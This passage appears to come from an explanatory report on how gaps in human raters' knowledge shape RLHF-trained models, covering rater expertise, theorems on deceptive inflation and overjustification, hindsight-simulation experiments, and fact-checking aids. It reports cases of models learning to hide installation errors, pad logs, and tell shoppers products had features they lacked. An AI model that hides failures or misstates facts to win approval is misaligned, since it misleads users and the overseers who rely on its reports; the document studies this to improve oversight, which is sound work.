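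People who had to look for errors before giving an overall score put more weight on most types of error than people who gave only a score. So a company could probably get somewhat better-informed choices by asking raters to check for errors first. This wouldn't help with errors that raters look for and still miss.

An unchecked claim matters when checking it could change the rater's choice. In an example from the study, one model was asked how to make sloe gin and gave a friendly recipe that described sloes as "prune plums". They are actually the small, bitter fruit of the blackthorn. If the other output had described them correctly but less cheerfully, a rater who looked up sloes might switch to it, because the first recipe would send the reader to buy the wrong fruit. Looking up sloes would not change her choice if she had already chosen the other output for its clearer steps, or if both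 recipes contained the same mistake.

### Knowledge of the subject

Looking things up helps raters less when they don't know what to look up. For example, an answer that recommends ibuprofen without mentioning diuretics may contain no false sentences. Only a rater who knows that the two drugs can interact would notice the omission.

Suppose two outputs give different doses of a children's medicine. A nurse might see at once that one is ten times too high. A rater without that knowledge may find both numbers equally plausible and choose the answer with the kinder tone. But if both doses were right and one output ended mid-sentence, the rater could choose correctly without any medical knowledge.

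In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that raters of answers from Google's Gemini models, who worked for the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic, had received new instructions for prompts on subjects they didn't know. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the old and new wording. Previously, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it. The new instructions read: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of it was missing, or if it had harmful content that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better.

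Google replied that its raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) names the spokesperson as Shira McNamara. Google also told Engadget that the new wording wouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

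Google is right that someone with no medical training can judge whether an answer about kidneys is well laid out. Her lack of training does no harm if the company keeps her layout rating separate from its accuracy ratings. If the company records only one overall choice, her preference for the layout will count as a preference for the whole answer, including the parts she didn't understand. The note she adds could prevent this if someone uses it to set her rating aside.

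Google says the ratings don't train the model directly. If so, the raters' mistakes won't pass straight into a reward model, but they could still affect the product. A team that used such ratings to choose which of two versions of a model to release could pick the worse one because of something the raters missed.

Google has since repeated this defence. According to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, a spokesperson told the Guardian that raters provide "external feedback on our products" and that their work doesn't directly affect the company's models. Raters have kept describing the same problem. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises another Guardian article, in which AI workers complained of having to assess medical answers they weren't qualified to judge. The SlashGear writer had also worked as a rater and found there was too little time to do the job thoroughly.

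People have long complained that raters lack the expertise or training their tasks require. A Bloomberg report quoted by OSnews describes people without specific expertise assessing Bard's answers about medication doses and state laws. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* presents a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87% of whom said they regularly got tasks for which they weren't adequately trained. Over half of those who had a set time for each task said it was often too short to do the work accurately. A union group and a campaigning organisation ran the survey, which relies on workers' own accounts, and not all of the workers rate chatbots. It is good evidence that the problem is common, but it doesn't measure how many comparisons are wrong.

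Some raters are highly educated, but not in the subject of the outputs they compare. The Christian Science Monitor reported that recruiters for companies competing for GlobalLogic work contacted people who mentioned writing, editing or a humanities PhD in their LinkedIn profiles. An anthropologist may judge very well whether an explanation is clear but not know which drugs are dangerous to take together.

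A rater who doesn't know enough to compare two outputs might ask a chatbot for help. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media that OpenAI has thousands of contractors working to improve its models and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. If any of them used AI to choose between outputs, OpenAI was recording a model's judgments as human ones.

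Malaviya and colleagues let their human judges swap a query if they didn't know the topic, a rule like GlobalLogic's old one. The judges had seven minutes for each example. The rules that most commercial raters follow are not public. Lambert describes them as intricate documents agreed between the company buying the data and its supplier. His example of a published set is the one OpenAI released for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. He adds that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

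Allowing raters to skip a comparison is better than making them guess, but it works only when they realize they don't know enough to judge. The rater with the ibuprofen question probably would not have skipped it, because ibuprofen is a familiar drug and the friendly answer is easy to follow.

Adding raters doesn't solve this problem if they all lack the same knowledge. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* points out that five reviewers who share a misunderstanding will agree and still be wrong. A company that checks its raters by how often they agree would miss the error.

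### What happens afterwards

Raters normally compare outputs before anyone has acted on them. Even the nurse, who knows the right dose, can only predict whether the parent will misread the instructions at two in the morning. She couldn't find out from an expert, a user or a search engine, because nobody knows yet.

Raters can sometimes judge an output by predicting its effects, without having to observe them. Hindustan Times gives the example of a public-service chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer marks the answer correct because the rules are accurate. Another marks it as a failure because someone who relied on it would miss the deadline. The article concludes that someone in authority has to decide what the chatbot is supposed to help people do before counting how many answers pass. That would settle much of the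 disagreement, but a reviewer who didn't know the scheme had a deadline couldn't have predicted that people would miss it, however clear her instructions were.

Other consequences are harder to foresee. Suppose a woman asks how to tell her brother that she can't lend him money again. One output suggests a short, firm message, and the other suggests a phone call. The rater might prefer the message because it is harder to argue with. If the rater knew that the brother would take the message as the end of the relationship and stop speaking to his sister for a year, she would probably choose the phone call. In other cases, knowing the outcome wouldn't change the choice. If someone baking a cake asks for 180°C in Fahrenheit, the correct answer is 356 even if the cake fails.

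The woman will either send the message or make the call, so even a rater who followed the case for a year would learn how one of them went and have to guess about the other. Firth's observer would know how both would have gone. Researchers have tried to get closer to this by showing raters a simulated outcome before they judge the outputs, but someone has to make sure the simulation is realistic.

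The outcome of a single case can also mislead. Suppose a model recommends the coast road to a driver, and a rockfall blocks it an hour later. The observer would know about the rockfall and might prefer the output that recommended the motorway. But the model will give similar advice to thousands of other drivers, and for them the coast road may usually be the better choice. Training the model on that one verdict would teach it to avoid the road because of an accident that nobody could have predicted.

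## How missing information shapes the trained model

When raters lack facts about the user, the truth of a claim, the subject or the consequences, this affects the trained model through their choices. Researchers have studied this effect with a mathematical model of how raters choose.

### The standard model of a rater's choice

Most mathematical work on RLHF assumes that raters choose according to this formula:

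P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (G(A) − G(B)))

G(A) is the return, the total value to the rater of everything that happens when the model produces output A. The symbol σ is the sigmoid function, the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The new term, β, is a positive number that measures how closely her choices follow the returns. If A's return is 2 higher than B's, a rater with a β of 0.5 picks A 73% of the time, compared with 88% for a rater with a β of 1. With a β close to zero, her choices are nearly random.

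The reward model's score r(A) is the company's estimate of G(A). If the formula is right, the company can recover G from enough comparisons, because it can calculate the gap between two outputs' returns from how often raters pick one over the other. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 proof by Skalse and colleagues that the full set of choice probabilities determines G except for a constant added to every value, which doesn't change which output is best.

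The formula doesn't account for what the rater doesn't know. Under it, the risk to the man's kidneys makes her less likely to choose the friendly answer even if nobody has told her about the diuretic. Using the formula therefore amounts to assuming that she meets Firth's full-information condition, at least for the facts she cares about.

Lang and colleagues drop that assumption. In their version, the rater sees only an observation, such as the text of an answer or a log of what the model did. She then assigns a probability to each thing that might really have happened. Her choice depends on the return she expects, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by those probabilities:

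P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (expected G given what she sees of A − expected G given what she sees of B))

This rater still has sensible values and weighs her expectations sensibly, so she can go wrong only through mistaken beliefs or an occasional slip. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic, since real raters have other weaknesses.

The company fits its reward model with the standard formula, as if the rater had seen everything. The scores therefore settle on the values that raters expected. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, the best model by RLHF's standard is the one whose outputs look best to the rater. They argue that the same holds for direct preference optimisation.

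### A confident answer and a hedged one

Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of question either by stating one answer confidently or by hedging, giving two possibilities and explaining how to check them. A correct confident answer is worth 10 to the user, a wrong one is worth −20 because they will act on it, and a hedged answer is worth 4.

The rater can't check the confident answer, but it reads well and she is 90% sure that it is right. She therefore expects it to be worth

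0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7,

which is more than 4, so she prefers it. If answers like this are really right only 60% of the time, their average value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.

A confident answer that is right with probability p is worth 30p − 20 on average, which is more than 4 only if p is above 80%. The rater believes p is above 80%, but it is actually below. She would prefer the worse answer whether she believed p was 82% or 99%. If she believed it was 70%, she would still be mistaken about the accuracy rate, but she would prefer the better answer.

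With a β of 0.5, she picks the confident answer with probability σ(0.5 × 3), or 82%. If she knew the accuracy rate was 60%, she would pick it with probability σ(0.5 × (−6)), or about 5%. Knowing the accuracy rate would therefore probably change her verdict, even though it wouldn't tell her whether the answer in front of her is right.

### Why more raters don't help

A company that doubted one rater's choice might ask a hundred others. If they all have the same 90% belief, about 82 of them will pick the confident answer, give or take four. With 10,000 raters, the share will be within about half a percentage point of 82%. The company will then have a very precise estimate that the confident answer seems better by 3, although it is actually worse by 6.

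Majority voting makes this worse. If five such raters judge each pair independently, the confident answer wins about 95% of the time.

Averaging does help with random mistakes. Raters who know about the 60% accuracy rate will still pick the confident answer one time in twenty, but over many comparisons the company can see how rare this is and calculate the correct gap of −6.

It also helps when raters' beliefs are wrong in different directions. Suppose a third of the raters think confident answers are right 40% of the time, a third think 60% and a third think 80%. The three groups pick the confident answer about 0%, 5% and 50% of the time, which averages 18%. The company would correctly conclude that the hedged answer is better, but it would estimate the gap as 3 instead of 6.

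Averaging raters' judgments removes random error but not shared ignorance, and much of raters' ignorance is probably shared, because they see the same two texts, have the same few minutes and react to the same cues. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, crowdworkers found fewer errors in the confident texts, while the researchers found more. If the crowdworkers' mistakes had been random, the two groups would probably have ranked the texts in the same order.

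### When the rater knows and the reward model doesn't

Better-informed raters may not be enough either. Suppose Firth's ideal observer did the rating, with the same values and the same β of 0.5. Because it would know whether each confident answer was right, it would pick the right ones over the hedged answer 95% of the time and the wrong ones almost never. Since 60% of the confident answers are right, confident answers would win about 57% of the comparisons.

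If the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, it will learn only that confident answers usually win, and will score them slightly higher than hedged ones. This is wrong, because confident answers are worth −2 on average. Each comparison counts as one win or one loss, even though a right confident answer beats the hedged one by 6 and a wrong one loses to it by 24.

The observer's knowledge is therefore useful only if the reward model can detect it in the text, or if the company asks the observer a different question. For example, if the company asked how a model that can't tell when it is right should answer questions of this kind, the observer would recommend hedging every time.

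### Looking better than it is

The most striking result in Lang and colleagues' paper, Theorem 4.5, describes what goes wrong when training rewards how good outputs look. It can be followed with one line of algebra. For any model, write J for the average true value of what it does and J_obs for how good this looks to the rater on average. Write E⁺ for the average amount by which she overestimates and E⁻ for the average amount by which she underestimates. Then

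J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

Suppose the truly best model and the model that is best by RLHF's standard are each not best by the other's standard. The model that is best by RLHF's standard then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best model, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. It must therefore have a larger E⁺, a smaller E⁻, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the two possibilities deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the model's work more, and the work looks better to her. In overjustification, she underestimates the work less, but the model does worse work to convince her. The theorem guarantees that at least one of the two occurs.

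In the example, RLHF selects a model that always answers confidently, but the truly best model always hedges. The rater judges hedged answers correctly, so E⁺ and E⁻ are both zero for the hedging model. She expects every confident answer to be worth 7. She underestimates the right ones by 3 and overestimates the wrong ones by 27, so E⁻ is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and E⁺ is 0.4 × 27 = 10.8. The confident model's true average value is −2, and adding the two errors gives her estimate, −2 + 10.8 − 1.8 = 7. This is deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification, because E⁻ is higher than for the hedging model.

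Lang and colleagues borrow a definition of deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, in this case a higher score. Calling a model deceptive in this sense doesn't imply that it intends anything.

The paper's example involves an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer. It has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The agent can skip CUDA, install it in the ordinary way, or install it while discarding any error messages. The rater sees only a log. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, she has to guess whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, a hidden failure looks better to her than a visible one, so training favours hiding errors. The assistant that claimed to have moved the dental appointment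 would benefit from the same kind of trust.

Suspicion causes a different problem, called overjustification. In a second example, the agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical work. A successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log, so a rater who suspects that the agent skipped the job will prefer a long log that proves otherwise, even though she would rather not read it. Training then favours the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

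The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, that the company has unlimited comparisons, that raters choose according to the belief-based formula, and that their beliefs don't depend on which model they are rating. If a rater knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly about the results, J_obs would equal J and the problem would disappear, even if she couldn't see what the model did on any one occasion. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

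The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect is. A model could meet the definition of deceptive inflation by looking very slightly better than it is, so the theorem can't show that RLHF does much damage in practice.

### What unlimited comparisons can't recover

A company might try to correct for what its raters don't know. If it knew that raters are 90% sure of confident answers, it could fit its reward model with the belief-based formula and work out what they really value. Theorem 5.2 limits how far this can succeed.

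In the example, the company learns from the 82% that raters expect the confident answer to be worth 3 more than the hedged one. If we keep the hedged answer at 4, the values x of a right answer and y of a wrong one must satisfy

0.9x + 0.1y = 7.

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. The table lists three and shows what each implies for a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Value of a right answer | Value of a wrong answer | What the rater expects | True average at 60% | What the model should do |
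|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −20 | 7 | −2 | Hedge |
| 8 | −2 | 7 | 4 | Either |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Answer confidently |

The rater in the last row doesn't care whether the answer is right, but she makes exactly the same choices as the rater in the first row, who thinks a wrong answer is a disaster. Even though the company knows precisely what its rater believes, it can't work out which of these values she has from any number of comparisons between these two kinds of answer.

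Theorem 5.2 gives the general rule. Suppose raters follow the belief-based formula, and the company knows their beliefs exactly and has unlimited comparisons. Then a set of returns fits the data if and only if it equals the true returns plus a constant and a second term that meets two conditions. The term must average to zero under every belief raters form, and it must be possible to produce it by adding up rewards for the individual states of the world along the way. Lang and colleagues call the set of such terms the ambiguity. Unlike Theorem 4.5, this result also holds when the same events can produce different observations.

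Sometimes there is no ambiguity. Suppose raters also judge confident answers on a harder subject, and are only 50% sure that these are correct. Under their true values, these answers have an expected value of −5, so the company gets a second equation, 0.5x + 0.5y = −5. The only solution to both equations is x = 10 and y = −20. Raters whose confidence varies therefore reveal more about their values than raters who are always equally sure.

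The company would still have to know the raters' beliefs. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small enough errors about beliefs lead to only small errors about values. In the example, a company that thought raters were 85% sure when they were 90% sure would calculate values of about 12 and −22 and still conclude that the model should hedge.

They also tried the correction on the two installation examples, with simulated raters whose beliefs they set. In three cases out of four, the corrected method found the best behaviour and ordinary RLHF didn't. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors because of the remaining ambiguity. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

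Doing this with real raters would be much harder, because their beliefs differ and they haven't assigned a probability to every possible state of a computer or a stranger's kidneys. Lang and colleagues suggest that researchers might instead model what raters expect about the few features that matter to them. A company could start by asking raters how likely they think each answer is to be correct.

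### Rating before and after the consequences

The raters in the installation examples are wrong about something that has already happened, but raters can also be wrong about what will happen once a user acts on an answer. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the second kind of error in *RLHS* and tested a remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

A conversation between a user and a model can be valued in two ways. Its foresight value is what the user should expect to get out of it, given what she believes when it ends. Its hindsight value is what she should expect according to a simulation of what happens next. The model's own words can raise the foresight value, because they help form her beliefs. They can't inflate the simulated outcome if the simulator never sees the conversation and works only from the facts and the user's decision.

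Their main test was an online shop. The customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three options to choose from. The chatbot can see the full list of features and the customer can't, so she has to ask. The list sometimes doesn't specify a feature. The researchers then calculated the true utility of her decision:

- If she buys nothing, it is 0.
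- If she buys something without the feature, it is −1.
- If she buys something with the feature, it is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid.

For example, if two 8K televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the more expensive one scores 0.77.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7b on 10,000 comparisons. In the version that imitates ordinary RLHF, the rater judged two shops' chatbots straight after the conversation. Customers' satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell. By the end, the average rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the average true utility was −0.71. The model had learned to tell customers that products had features they lacked. In one conversation, the product list didn't specify a $1,010 television's resolution, but the chatbot said it had 8K and the customer bought it.

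In the other version, the rater first learned whether the product the customer bought met her requirement. The average rating was lower, at 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the large model that simulated the outcomes with the small model they were training, true utility was 0.12. The improvement was nearly as large even though the small model predicted outcomes less accurately.

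A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, took the place of human raters in training. It played the customer, made the purchases and compared the chatbots. To check it, the researchers had 30 people judge each of 10 scenarios. Llama agreed with the majority of people about the better shop in all 10, and its actions, such as buying a product or leaving, matched people's 95% of the time. That is encouraging, but 10 scenarios is very few. A model that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match it in all 10 about 6% of the time. The experiment shows that feedback from a judge that can be misled may produce a misleading model, but it is only indirect evidence that human raters would be misled as badly.

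To test the trained models, the researchers recruited 200 participants to shop with chatbots based on Llama-3-8b, half with the model trained on immediate feedback and half with the one trained on hindsight feedback. Each participant rated the service after deciding what to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

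| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they learned the outcome. A company that collected ratings at that point would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

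Some of the harm extended beyond shopping. On a test of recognising made-up answers, Llama-3-8b's accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback about shopping, but was 58% after training on hindsight feedback.

Even with hindsight feedback, a rater can lack a fact that would change her verdict. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $770 and one at $950. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. A rater who then learned that the racks were adjustable would be satisfied, because she would not know about the cheaper machine.

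Consequences are also unusually easy to simulate in the shop, because there is a list of which televisions have 8K. No such list exists for the man with the bad back. If the simulator's input left out that he takes a diuretic, it would probably report that the ibuprofen eased his pain, and a rater who read that might become more confident in the wrong answer.

### Do people judge trained models less accurately?

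If training rewards outputs for looking good, people should find the trained model's mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people a few minutes to judge whether an output was correct, and found that they made more errors after the model was trained. On questions about a long passage, their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% (worse than chance) with one reward model and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another. On programming problems, it rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

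It isn't clear how far this applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage the questions were about, so they could reward an answer for sounding plausible but couldn't check whether it was right. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each passage, which in well over 80% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

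When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and changed the prompts, training raised accuracy above 70%. The full passage can't be the whole explanation for the difference, because the reward no longer rose at the expense of correct answers even when they cut the passages short again and kept the other changes, although accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the study with people. They report that Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design.

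The higher error rates still fairly measure what happened with those particular models, but they are weak evidence about companies that give their reward models the material they need. The dispute also fits the calculation about Firth's observer, since even perfect raters couldn't have taught a reward model to recognise correct answers about a passage it never saw.

### What raters believe about the model's abilities

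Raters may also be wrong about what the model will be able to do once trained. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who sees a video of the car driving perfectly along the cliff may prefer it. But if the trained car is a little unsteady and has learned to take the cliff road, it will sometimes go over the edge.

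In their account, the rater judges each action by how well things would go afterwards if a driver of the ability she imagines were in control. She should therefore hold whichever belief leads to the best trained model that the available comparisons can produce, which may be that the model is fairly bad. If the model can behave perfectly and there are unlimited error-free comparisons, she should assume that it will behave perfectly.

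They also prove a limit on the harm that a wrong belief can do. Suppose the rater's estimate of the value of one action in one situation is off by δ. The trained model's expected return then falls by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ is a number below 1 that says how much the next step counts compared with the present one. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can cost at most 10. If she is wrong about several actions, the largest error sets the limit. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps and never slip, and that the trained model follows every preference exactly.

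To test the idea, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a small grid with a goal and a cliff, and gave it a fixed chance of making a random move. When the agent never moved at random, feedback from raters who knew this led to an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 for raters who thought half its moves would be random. When half the moves really were random, the average return was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who expected no random moves. Accurate beliefs usually gave the best result, but with a 10% chance of random moves, raters who expected none did better than raters who expected 10%.

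They also showed that people's beliefs can be changed. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, and others watched it drift across lanes and crash. All then compared pairs of legal drives, one faster and one more cautious. Those who saw the crash preferred the cautious drives more often than those who saw the good driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis left out over 40% of the participants, mostly because they failed quality checks, and used only answers that people were extremely confident about.

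A rater has a reason to look beyond the answer in front of her. Even if she has checked that a confident answer is right, preferring it may teach the model to be confident about similar questions that it will get wrong. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the model's known limitations and showing them recent examples of its behaviour as training goes on.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested what happens when raters can see quantities that are normally hidden from them. Participants learned the rules of a game in which a delivery van loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. One group also saw the total points scored on each route. Another also saw each route's regret, meaning how many points the van had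 lost by not making the best possible moves. A control group saw only the routes.

Nobody told the participants to use the numbers, but their choices followed the number they saw more closely than the control group's choices did. Reward models fitted to those choices also led to near-perfect play more often than the control group's, except that the group that saw the points tied with the control group at the largest amount of data.

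The researchers describe this as a proof of concept because their software needed the true scoring rule to calculate the numbers, and that rule is what RLHF is supposed to learn. A company that could already calculate the −2 for the confident answer and the 4 for the hedged one wouldn't need a rater.

They also tried two methods that don't require hidden numbers. Teaching participants to work out a route's points or regret changed their choices in the game they had trained on. In a different game, only the participants who had learned to add up points still chose differently from the control group. Rewording the question, for example to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", had smaller effects and didn't always push people in the intended direction. These groups had only nine or ten people each.

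The accuracy rate in the confident-answer example is easier to supply than the final values. A company can measure how often its model's confident answers are right on questions with known answers, and show raters the result. A rater who learned that the rate was 60% would switch to the hedged answer without checking any claims, but she would have to trust that the model is right about as often on questions nobody has checked.

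## Giving raters search results and quoted evidence

Even if a rater knows how often a model's confident answers are right, she needs evidence about a particular answer's claims to find out whether it is wrong. Developers have therefore tried having a model or a search engine find that evidence and show it beside the answer.

### Answers that quote their sources

An early attempt was OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the web with Bing, copy out passages and write an answer that cited them. The passages were mainly there to help the raters. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues argue in *WebGPT* (2021) that it is very hard to judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, but much easier to judge whether a set of passages supports it.

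Raters didn't have to do any research of their own. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy each source was and marked how well the sources supported each claim, then chose the better answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge. For most of the project, though, raters could skip every step except the final choice nine times out of ten.

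The raters usually had at least an undergraduate degree and spent about ten minutes on each comparison, much longer than Hosking's crowdworkers. Two raters agreed 73% of the time, counting a tie called by only one of them as half an agreement. The researchers used only the final choice for the reward model, and they merged "much better" with "better".

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar DeepMind system. The model could quote only the exact words of a page that Google had found, so raters could be sure that a quotation was real. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, then chose between two answers. The researchers gave the reward model the same quotations, so it could learn from the evidence as well as the answer.

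Raters found GopherCite's best answers both plausible and supported for 80% of one set of factual questions and 67% of a set asking for simple explanations. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, they found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported, but when they judged the same answers against TruthfulQA's lists of correct and incorrect ones, only 22.2% were both truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The raters' comments suggest that they knew this wasn't literally true. A true answer would have been hard to support, because few web pages mention that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

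A real quotation from a sensible source can also mislead. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing a study to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. Nakano and colleagues warn that their training method rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

The confident-answer example shows how this could undo the benefit of quotations. In that example, 60% of confident answers are right, and a rater should prefer one to the hedged answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right. If the model can find a supporting quotation for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then out of 100 confident answers, 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones will have a quotation. A quoted answer is therefore right 82% of the time (54 out of 66), so the rater should prefer it to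 the hedged answer.

Training on her choices then rewards the model for quoting. Suppose it gets better at finding quotations for its wrong answers and now has one for 60% of them. Then 54 right answers and 24 wrong ones have a quotation, so a quoted answer is right only 69% of the time. The hedged answer is now the better choice, but a rater who trusts quotations as much as before will keep choosing the quoted one.

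### Passages compared with explanations

A chatbot can also read the sources and tell the rater what they show. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works better than showing people the passages. They asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each. Half the claims were true, and all came from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others.

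The researchers divided the crowdworkers into five groups of 16. The first saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had picked out, and the third saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, based on those paragraphs. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one that the claim was true and one that it was false.

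People who saw only the claims judged 59% of them correctly, compared with 73% for those who had the paragraphs and 74% for those who had the explanation. The explanation took about a minute per claim to read, and the paragraphs took two and a half. But the results are very different for the 22% of claims on which ChatGPT's verdict was wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong |
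|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. This is called over-reliance, when people follow an assistant into an error they would not have made alone. Some said they found the explanation convincing because it quoted the paragraphs, even though the quotations or the reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

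People can also under-rely on the assistant, getting an item wrong when the assistant had it right. One person who had both kinds of help was judging a false claim that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT had correctly concluded that the evidence didn't support the claim, but the person decided it was true after finding only a couple of tours in the paragraphs.

For nearly one claim in five, the retrieved paragraphs lacked at least one sentence that people needed, and people were less accurate on those claims. They were also fairly confident in their wrong judgements, so a company couldn't safely rely on raters to report when the evidence was inadequate. With only 16 people in each group, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. The model was a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and a current one would probably be wrong less often.

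### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a larger series of experiments at Google DeepMind using 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people from a pool trained in fact-checking judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority view became the gold label.

The researchers also trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to check facts. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each one and selected the most useful quotations. It then explained what the quotations implied and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the model 50 times on every sentence, threw out runs with formatting errors and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence.

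The raters came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. The researchers had screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In the first wave, 475 people judged the sentences without help from the AI, though they could search the web. Single ratings matched the gold label 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time according to the main text, or 84.7% according to the appendix. Both figures are below the AI fact-checker's 87.7%.

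The fact-checker did much worse on sentences where its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the raters' majority verdict. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, better than either the raters or the AI achieved alone. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, so it might work less well on new ones.

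### What to put in front of the rater

In the second wave, the researchers tested which kind of help made people most accurate on the sentences the AI was unsure about. They ran ten conditions, each with a different group of about 72 raters on average. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and the last saw two full outputs side by side, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers call this last condition a debate.

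The table shows the results for the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the group without help, and "no clear change" means the difference was not significant. Raters in the two conditions without a verdict evidently saw the fact-checker's reasoning.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Fact-checker right | Fact-checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
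| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Reasoning without a verdict (two versions) | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | No clear change | Better | Worse |
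| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two opposed outputs | 64.9% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |

A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3% for the group without help, but the appendix gives 67.3%. The appendix figure fits the separate results for right and wrong verdicts, so the gain from quotations was probably about six points, not the four implied by the caption.

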